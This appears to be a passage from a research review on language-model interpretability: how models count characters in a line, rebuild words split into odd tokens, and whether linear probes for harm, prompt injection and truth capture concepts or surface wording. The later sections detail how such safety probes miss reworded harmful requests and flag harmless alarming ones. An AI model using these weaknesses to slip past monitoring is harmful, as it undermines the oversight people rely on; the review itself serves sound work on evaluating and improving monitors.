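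Written reasoning can help because spelling a word out gives the model each letter as a separate token. MW and JB noticed this in GPT-J. Asked directly whether "peace" contains a "g", it tended to answer yes, as it did for almost any letter, but when it spelled the word it left the "g" out. A model that can run code needs even less knowledge of spelling, because it can copy the word into a program that counts the letters. A chatbot's correct answer is therefore weak evidence about what its hidden states contain. Larni and colleagues recommend using a program for edit distances and character positions. They didn't test closed models, so their scores may understate what the best current systems can do.

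### How Claude counts the characters in a line

Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, including emails, source code and scanned articles. To predict where such a line ends, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their examples, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model would have to start a new one.

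The model builds the character count from the lengths of the tokens, which can be read from their embeddings. Several attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths. Each head roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, then adjusts the estimate up for long tokens and down for short ones. The heads cover different parts of the line. The sum of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers together reach 0.97.

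Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges are wider at higher counts, so the model distinguishes small counts more precisely than large ones.

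A linear probe can still predict the count from the hidden state with an R² of 0.985. It finds a direction along which the count rises steadily, much as height rises steadily as someone climbs a spiral staircase. The representation also turns, as the staircase does, and the model uses that turning too.

### Why a curve helps

A curve can represent 150 counts with vectors of about the same length while keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. If the counts were spaced along a straight line, either neighbours would be hard to tell apart or the largest counts would need very long vectors.

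The other advantage is that the model can compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product after multiplying each by learned weights. If the count i and the width k were plain numbers, the result would be proportional to i × k, which doesn't show whether they are close. Suppose instead that each number is a point on a circle, two degrees further round for each character, and that the head's weights rotate one circle by an extra ten degrees, or five characters. The score is then

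score = cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

and it is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

| Width | Characters so far | Product of the numbers | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 45 | 4,500 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 95 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 before the rotation, and close to 1 after it when the count is slightly below the width. One head alone could not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

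The model then has to compare this space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, it represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary calculated from average hidden states predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the remaining errors occur because the model can't always predict the next word.

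### Testing the count by changing it

To check that Claude uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing it from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another:

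h′ = h − μ(true count) + μ(new count)

This changed whether the model started a new line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. The experiment is also evidence that the code is abstract, because the averages came from many different texts. A vector for "20 characters" works in a sentence about aluminium even though most of the sentences averaged to make it were about other things.

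Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker used in programmers' records of code changes, as they would to a line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The model's representation of the count is therefore general across subjects, but the way the model computes it depends partly on familiar formatting.

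### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. It measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place and how well a linear probe could recover the number of characters since the previous break.

| Model | Correct line breaks | R² of the best linear probe |
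|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (GPT-2) |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 |

In the stronger models, the average hidden states formed a smooth curve, with three dimensions capturing at least 94% of the variation. The count was easiest to read between the third and eighteenth layers, somewhat later than in Claude. Model size didn't explain the differences between models, since Pythia 410M did far better than the larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suggests the training data matter more.

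A linear probe's score was also a poor guide to how well a model predicted line breaks. The probe recovered the count slightly better from Pythia 160M than from Pythia 410M, though the larger model predicted nearly twice as many line breaks. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe scored only 0.49, although models in that family placed at least 64% of the breaks correctly.

This is only a partial reproduction. T-Tech didn't change the hidden states, so the experiment can't show that the open models use the curve. All the lines also had the same maximum width, so it couldn't test how a model compares its count with different widths.

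Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence from a small model trained to predict line breaks. The curve emerged at about the time the model began to place breaks accurately. Removing the subspace for the count had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed. That model was also trained on only one line width.

### A reusable code without a single direction

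The character count is a surface property, but its code is reusable in a way that many codes for meaning are not. The usual tests for a shared direction could miss this. On the toy circle, the step from 10 to 20 characters is at right angles to the step from 55 to 65 and opposite to the step from 100 to 110, so a linear probe trained to tell 10 characters from 20 would put 100 and 110 in the wrong order. Someone who looked only for a constant direction would conclude that the model has separate codes for short and long lines.

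Steering has the same limitation. Adding larger multiples of one vector moves a hidden state in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. Gurnee and colleagues instead moved the hidden state from one point on the curve to another, which required knowing the curve's shape. They had made little progress with one-dimensional linear probes and activation patching, and found the curve only after using sparse autoencoder features to identify which quantities the model tracks.

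## What happens when the same word is split into different tokens?

Language models usually combine the tokens of a split word in their first layers, so that the hidden state at the last token represents the whole word. This often works even for splits that never occurred in training. But some splits lead a model to read a different word, and unusual splits do more harm in some languages than in English.

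### Rebuilding "unhappiness"

A tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which the model then has to combine. Researchers call this process detokenization.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model combines the tokens of a split word, such as "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention heads at "appiness" first gather information about "un" and "h". Feed-forward blocks at the same position then supply a representation of the whole word. On this account, the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words it can represent as units even if they have no token of their own.

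Researchers split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which token's embedding was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. At layer 15, the closest token was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo caused the split, the model recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

A word like "unhappiness" has no embedding of its own to compare with, so the researchers put the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model wrote out 64% of the words correctly from hidden states in layers 5 to 7, and 77% from at least one layer. It failed on the other 23% at every layer. These words may be missing from the inner lexicon, but the test is demanding because the model has to spell out a word from a vector it has never received as input.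 A probe might still detect some of the word's meaning in the hidden state.

Causal evidence suggests that feed-forward layers help models put split words back together. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the feed-forward outputs that pointed to the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs had little effect. They also split the names of countries and asked for their capitals. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs for the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random outputs.

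Models also build parts of a word before the whole word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Layla", which one tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could decode "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and "Layla" at the third piece in the fifth layer.

### What each part of the model contributes

In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined these steps in twelve models. They split words that normally have one token and measured how closely the result matched the whole word:

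canonicity = cos(hidden state at the last piece, hidden state of the single token)

Both hidden states came from the second-to-last layer. Canonicity also predicts behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, the most likely next token was the same as after the whole word for 78% of the splits in the top fifth by canonicity and 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

A model can fail to treat the pieces of a split word as that word, even when the split looks sensible to a person. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

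To find out what each part of the model does, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of splits that share one piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

They then used activation patching to copy outputs from the successful run into the failed one. When the last piece was the same, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, making the hidden state for "err" + "or" more like the one for "poor". When the first piece was the same, copying this output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one.

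This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues about the order of the steps. But Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the feed-forward block looks words up in a store, because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the block's output. That is weak evidence, since scaling a vector retrieved from a store could also change the hidden state smoothly.

In longer words, the middle pieces pass on information about the first piece. Busigin and Pinter measured how many layers Llama 2 7B needed to close 80% of the gap when only the first piece differed. The model needed three layers for words split into two pieces, six layers for words split into three, and seven layers for words split into six.

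All twelve models had the same two stages, but the depth of these stages depended on how the model encodes token positions. For words split into two tokens, models whose attention uses relative positions needed about one to five layers. Older designs, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, needed five to ten.

In Llama 2 7B, a linear probe can predict whether a split will succeed from the hidden states after only three layers. Busigin and Pinter built the probe from the difference between the average hidden states of successful and failed splits. Its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. They tested it only on the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, so it would probably do worse on those in between.

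These results may not apply to rare words, technical terms or names. Canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison, so the study covers only words common enough to have their own token. The usual split of a name such as "Layla" appears in the training data, which should make the name easier for the model to rebuild than an artificially split word. But the name is also rarer, and the model has no single embedding for it.

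### How much of a model's ability survives

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested whole prompts with unusual splits in June 2025. They gave three instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to answer requests, 20 English benchmarks. On average, the models kept the following shares of their usual scores:

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
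| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of easy science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into one token per character, so it kept 43% of its score. But guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so OLMo kept only 19% of its advantage over guessing.

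Unusual splits can also help. Separating letters makes rhymes easier for probes to read, as described earlier, and it raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right raised Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, react very differently. When a base model received a question one character at a time, its answer began "I aam glade tio hear", though it had understood some of the question. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat oddly split words, the base model was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. But when they asked the models to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where one word was misspelled and the other was correct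 but oddly split, both did about as well as guessing (48.2% and 55.8%).

Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognise the words but treat them as misspelled because of how they were split. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. Further training runs support this, as a small Llama model learned to give fluent answers only if its training data clearly separated requests from responses. With markers between the two, 79% of the words in its output were common English words, compared with only 7% when the markers were missing.

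### Why some languages suffer more

In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended these tests to 27 languages and six tasks. The average losses, as a share of each model's usual score, were:

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
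| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

They link the differences between languages to fragmentation, the number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, and about ten times as many for Odia, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. One reason is that most of the text used to build tokenizers is in Latin letters. A tokenizer may even split single characters of a poorly covered script into bytes.

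Fragmentation could make a word harder to rebuild because the model has to combine more pieces, each less informative about the word, but the statistical evidence for this is limited. In Ghosh and Jyothi's regressions for four languages, questions with more tokens per word were more likely to be answered incorrectly after a random split. The effect was clear in English and Chinese but small in Basque and Italian. The regressions compare questions within a language, so they can't explain the differences between languages. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they didn't separate fragmentation from other causes, such as the amount of training data.

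To test whether longer inputs caused the drop in accuracy, they used only splits with at most 5% more tokens than usual. Accuracy on science questions still fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 5.3 in Arabic, but by only 0.1 in English and 0.2 in Chinese. Length therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the average fall over 24 languages was only about 3 points, perhaps because these splits leave most tokens unchanged.

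A small loss in accuracy can also be misleading. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into characters, so there are only about 13 ways to split a typical sentence, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. With one token per character, Gemma's accuracy in Gujarati fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, while Qwen's fell only from 54.3% to 52.8% because its input hardly changed.

Ghosh and Jyothi also used hidden states to match sentences with their translations. Unusual splits reduced accuracy in all three models. Thai was the most sensitive language, but well-resourced European languages also lost a lot of accuracy, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were more stable. This pattern doesn't fit a simple link between fragmentation and lost accuracy, though languages with high initial scores also had more to lose. They used only the last token's final hidden state, so the ranking of languages might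 differ at earlier layers.

### Training with varied splits

If models struggle because they have seen only one split of each word, training them on several should help. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (April 2026) by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about words and letters, such as which of four words ends in "o". After training with canonical tokens, the model was 94.0% accurate on canonical tokens, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points on random splits. When the training data had about one extra split for every two tokens, the drop was at most 0.6 points, and accuracy on canonical tokens hardly changed.

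A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was given ten solved examples instead of extra training. When the questions were randomly split into tokens, it lost 13.6 points on questions about letters but only 1.9 points on questions about everyday physics.

Training on varied splits does more harm when a model learns from scratch. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model this way and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity fell from 475 to 30 on text with extra splits but rose from 30 to 53 on ordinary text. Such a model has to learn to produce unusual splits as well as read them. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying the splits in the questions and keeping the answers in canonical tokens.

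The researchers also measured whether training brought the hidden states for different splits closer together. For 1,000 common words, they compared the canonical hidden state with those for 50 random splits, after scaling all vectors to length 1:

d = ‖h(split) − h(canonical)‖

Fine-tuning on canonical tokens didn't reduce this distance, but fine-tuning on varied splits did, especially in the deeper layers. *StochasTok* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained from scratch. Training on varied splits led each layer to bring the versions of a word closer together, while ordinary training didn't. Smaller distances alone don't prove that the model identifies words better, because they would also shrink if the hidden states of all words became more alike. The gains in accuracy make that explanation less likely.

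It's less clear that this robustness carries over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English questions, with up to 30 versions of each, and its average accuracy on random splits across all the languages they tested rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on canonical tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random splits barely changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6%, although they call the training an effective remedy.

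### Where to read a word's hidden state

A word's meaning is usually best read from the hidden state at its last token. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish real words from scrambled pieces of words. It reached 89% accuracy on the last token and 61% on the one before it. Hidden states at earlier tokens can't contain information from later ones, so averaging over all the tokens would mix the state for "Layla" with those for "L" and "Lay".

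Li and Subramani also used the last piece of each split word in their study of inflection. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared using the last piece with averaging the pieces when probing the model mT5 for grammatical properties. Accuracy was 82.6% with the last piece and 75.3% with the average. Part of this advantage may come from endings such as "-ed", which the last piece already contains.

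A word's last token is less useful for identifying which tokens the word contains. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in multi-token words, information about the earlier tokens disappears from the last token's hidden state in the early layers. A probe for the beginning of a word's spelling may therefore need the earlier positions.

A probe trained on one-token words can fail on split words even when it reads the last piece. Suppose that the probe's weights and the hidden states all have length 1. The probe's score for a split word can then differ from its score for the whole word by at most the distance between the two hidden states, which depends on their cosine c:

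change in score ≤ √(2 − 2c)

In Llama 2 7B, the average canonicity was 0.97 for the most successful fifth of splits and 0.65 for the least successful fifth. At these values, splitting a word can change the probe's score by up to 0.24 and 0.84, respectively. If the whole word scores 0.5 above the threshold, only the split with lower canonicity can reverse the probe's answer. Whether it does depends on the probe's direction, since the hidden states of the whole word and the split word may differ mainly in ways that don't affect the score.

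Testing on new words won't reveal this problem if each word is a single token. Even if the test includes multi-token words, an average score can hide it. Acharya and colleagues didn't evaluate their spelling probes separately on single-token and multi-token words, and they list this among the probes' limitations.

The choice of layer matters too, because the model needs more layers to combine the pieces of longer words. A layer that works for English may therefore be too early for Hindi or Odia. Middle layers are safer, but they don't remove every effect of tokenization. *TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states before and after rewriting computer code in ways that changed its tokens. For some spacing changes, the hidden states remained dissimilar even in the middle layers.

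## Do probes for harm and truth read the concept or the wording?

Linear probes for harm and truth usually pick up a mixture of the concept and its typical wording. A probe trained on a narrow set of harmful requests can depend almost entirely on their phrasing. Better-trained probes capture information that simple word statistics miss, but they still flag many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Truth probes generalize across quite different kinds of statement, though not to every kind of lie.

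A probe can fail on new wording because the model uses separate codes for the same concept in different wordings, or because the probe learned an easier cue. The failures of harm probes mostly fit the second explanation, while the evidence on truth probes is more divided.

### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

People who train harm probes usually take their harmful and harmless examples from different collections, which also differ in style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined the consequences in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On new requests from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On other collections, accuracy collapsed:

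| Model | Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The probes missed most of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, all of which are harmful. Reading the hidden states at the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem.

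A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The usual test is too easy, because a detector can pass it without any information about what a request means. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

To find out what the probes rely on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These "cleaned" requests should be labeled harmless, but the probes flagged 63–92% of them as harmful across the models and collections in this test. One Llama probe flagged 79.4% of the cleaned AdvBench requests, an accuracy of 20.6%.

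GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests, and accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. But the higher accuracy doesn't show that they could recognise harmless content, because a probe that labels all unfamiliar text as harmless would do just as well on the paraphrases. The HarmBench results suggest that these probes did something similar.

Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

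The cleaned requests are an imperfect test. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that resemble the original words, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned requests may look like misspelled harmful ones. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether the original requests were safe, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time, but the researchers didn't ask them about the cleaned versions.

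Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn shallow patterns instead of harm. This describes their probes fairly but is little evidence about the models. Harm and phrasing predicted the label about equally well in the training data, so a probe could pick up the phrasing even if the model had an abstract code for harm. The result is strong evidence for the easier-cue explanation but almost no evidence for separate codes.

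### How much is due to the threshold?

A probe can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still have poor accuracy. If its scores are uniformly lower on a new collection of requests, the old threshold will miss most of the harmful ones, although a lower threshold would catch them. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy.

Their figures do show that the threshold isn't the whole problem. The Gemma probe in the table flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The flagged instructions must have scored higher than every harmful request, so no threshold can separate the two sets. But the probe may have scored the other 90% lower than every harmful request, so its AUROC could be anything up to about 0.90.

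*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) shows more clearly how the choice of threshold can change a probe's results. Tsatsos trained harm probes for four models on XSTest and tested them on toxic requests from another collection, OR-Bench. The probes caught 59–81% of these requests with their default threshold, but only 19–34% with a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest. The second result alone might suggest that the probes had learned almost nothing about harm.

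In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations, then tested them on the collection left out. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was about 0.81. This is much better than the table above suggests, but the probe still ranked about one in five pairs of harmful and harmless requests the wrong way round. In earlier work by Fomin, AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on left-out collections than on familiar ones. Wang and colleagues used different layers and harmless examples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the fixed threshold and narrow training data account for much of the collapse.

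David and Fomin also measured how well a direction for malicious requests transfers to a source it wasn't trained on. The AUROC was 0.96 in a Qwen model, 0.93 in Llama and 0.74 in a Gemma model. Gemma's rose to 0.93 when a short instruction to classify the request came after it. Llama and Qwen therefore seem to have a shared representation of malicious requests from different sources, while Gemma's seems to depend more on what the model has to do next. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself, and attacks from different sources may share surface features as well as malicious intent.

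### Changing only the training data

If the hidden states represent the concept in a usable form and the probe has missed it, better training examples should help without any change to the model. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on prompt injection, a different kind of harm in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

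Researchers usually train injection probes on conversations that contain an attack, labeling the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as positive and the other moments as negative. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a detector can pass the usual test without using the text or the hidden states. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

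They then compared each attack with two harmless cases from the same point in the same task. One was identical except that it had no injection, and the other had a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The following figures are medians over six models.

| Probe | Flags cases without an injection | Flags harmless notices | AUROC, attack against no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 80% | 98% | 0.87 |
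| New classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, extra examples | 17% | 11% | 0.98 |

The extra examples included harmless cases of both kinds. The last two rows use the same type of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the training data. False alarms on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, also fell from 81% to 33%, even though the training data contained no such examples. This is good evidence that the earlier probes had missed information the model already represented.

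The evidence is weaker for applications that the probe hadn't seen in training. False alarms fell there too, but the AUROC was 0.92, only slightly above the 0.91 for the same classifier trained on the usual data. The probe gave lower scores in new applications, so part of the fall in false alarms may be another threshold effect. At its default threshold, it caught only 58% of the attacks that had no special formatting. The extra examples also improved a filter that sees only the text, so the gain doesn't prove that the probe uses an abstract representation in the hidden states.

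### What harm probes read beyond the text

Text-only classifiers are a stricter baseline for harm probes than random labels. If a classifier given only the letters or words of a request does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents harm abstractly. The comparison is most useful when the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests.

The harmless requests in XSTest sound harmful. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the 450 requests in XSTest into eight groups by topic and type, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters. The second row of the table gives results for probes trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, where the harmless requests also sound harmful.

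| Test | Text-only classifier, AUROC | Probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new groups | 0.73 | 0.88–0.93 |
| OR-Bench, toxic against alarming but harmless | 0.64 | 0.67–0.84 |

The probes beat the text classifier on every group of XSTest in all four models. This counts against the idea that the probes only detect alarming words, and their success on new groups supports the idea that the models represent harmfulness in a shared way across different kinds of request. But the text classifier had to learn everything from a few hundred requests, while a language model has already learned what words like "person" and "process" mean from its training. The probes could benefit from the model's knowledge of individual words without reading the harmfulness of the whole request.

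On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage was much smaller, ranging from 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the uncertainty intervals overlap, to 0.20 in the largest Qwen model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 0–3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The probes therefore respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. The labels came from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so some of these errors may be disagreements about borderline requests.

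Tsatsos's results partly support Wang and colleagues, but they show that the same type of probe can look good or bad depending on how the harmless examples were chosen. They don't establish why performance drops on OR-Bench. Tsatsos didn't train a probe on several collections like OR-Bench and test it on another, which would help show whether the model has a shared representation that the probe missed or separate representations for different collections.

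### Requests with misleading cues

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for properties unrelated to harm. They trained probes on 1,600 requests to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it requires any processing of that information, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They then tested the probes on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with misleading wording.

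One misleading request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent should check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right, which guessing would do 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
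| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 60% |
| Word and word-pair counts | 83% | 39% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84% | 37% |

Sentence embeddings are a stronger baseline than word counts because they come from a model trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences, but they did no better than word counts on the misleading requests. The probes therefore recovered information that neither baseline captured. Their accuracy still fell by 34 points, so they relied partly on the same cues as the baselines. Probes on three other models gave similar results, with 58–62% accuracy on the misleading requests.

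Of the three properties, changes in the world is the weakest test of abstraction, because Choo and colleagues labelled it strictly by the verbs in the request. "Find a hotel" doesn't count as a change, even if the user plans to book one. A probe can therefore get this label right from the wording. On misleading requests aimed at a single property, the Llama probe was 97% accurate for changes in the world, 73% for outside information and 67% for processing. The last two scores are only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing.

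The drop fits the easier-cue explanation because little in the training data would have taught the probes to ignore these cues. However, Choo and colleagues used the misleading requests only for testing. They also didn't check whether the models themselves could classify these requests, so some of the probes' errors may come from requests that the models also misclassify.

### Reusing a harm probe on a distilled model

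A code might stay the same when the wording changes but differ after a developer updates the model. Tsatsos tested this by training a probe on a base model and applying it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

In each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one. This direction was 30–35° from the base model's in the distilled models and 17–34° from it in the chat models. Yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011 in the distilled models and 0.027 in the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

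A simple calculation shows why a rotation of this size does little damage. Suppose that the scores for safe and unsafe requests have the same bell-shaped spread, and let d be the distance between their averages divided by that spread. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on that model itself had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. If the direction rotates by 35° and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos 35° = 0.82 of this distance. That leaves d = 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.89. The base model's probe actually reached 0.90.

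Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a request starts with "How". Most rotated about as much as the harm direction, so distillation doesn't seem to affect the harm direction in particular.

The requests were the same for every model, so this experiment doesn't test whether the probes still work when the wording changes. A probe that responds to alarming words would also transfer if the new model represented those words in the same way. The transferred probes wrongly flagged 38–68% of the alarming but harmless requests in the distilled models, up from 29–42% in the base models, even though AUROC barely changed.

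### Rewording true and false statements

Truth probes face a similar problem, since true and false statements can also differ in how familiar they are. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports one of the largest failures, in models trained to answer incorrectly. A direction for honesty, learned on questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on familiar wording. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59 in all five models.

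Replacing individual words hurt the probe's performance about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. Back-translation changes the wording more, so it should have hurt performance more if wording alone were responsible. Something else may have contributed, such as the models memorising particular questions during training. The probe's direction stayed the same throughout, so we can't tell whether the models represented the concept along a different direction after the rewording or the probe had learned the wrong cue.

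In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered every statement in a dataset, trained a new probe on the altered statements, and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. Because this probe learns its direction from altered statements rather than the originals, it doesn't have to transfer to new wording. If it still does badly, the hidden states of the altered statements must separate true from false less clearly, at least at the position and layer the probe reads.

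They tested ten models and used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered text was. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, a nonlinear probe gave these results:

| Alteration | Perplexity | AUROC of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or stray punctuation | rises | falls as perplexity rises |
| Unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | rises | falls as perplexity rises |
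| Translation into French or Spanish | hardly changes | falls more than perplexity predicts |
| Negation, with the labels reversed | hardly changes | hardly changes |

Linear probes showed a similar overall decline, starting from an AUROC of at least 0.96. In one comparison, the decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and slight in Gemma 3 4B. The models' own true-or-false judgements also became less accurate, which suggests the problem isn't limited to probes. The decline was no smaller for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

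Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragile and tied to familiar wording. Other causes could produce at least part of the fall:

- **Changed meaning.** A typo in a name or number can alter a statement's truth, and a translation program can make mistakes. If the alterations reversed the truth of one statement in ten, a perfect truth detector would have an AUROC of only 0.90.
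- **The wrong place to look.** The researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and always read the last token. After an alteration, the information may be clearer at another layer or position.
- **More variation.** Random typos make the hidden states differ in irrelevant ways. A probe with the same number of examples will then find the truth direction less reliably, even if that direction hasn't moved.

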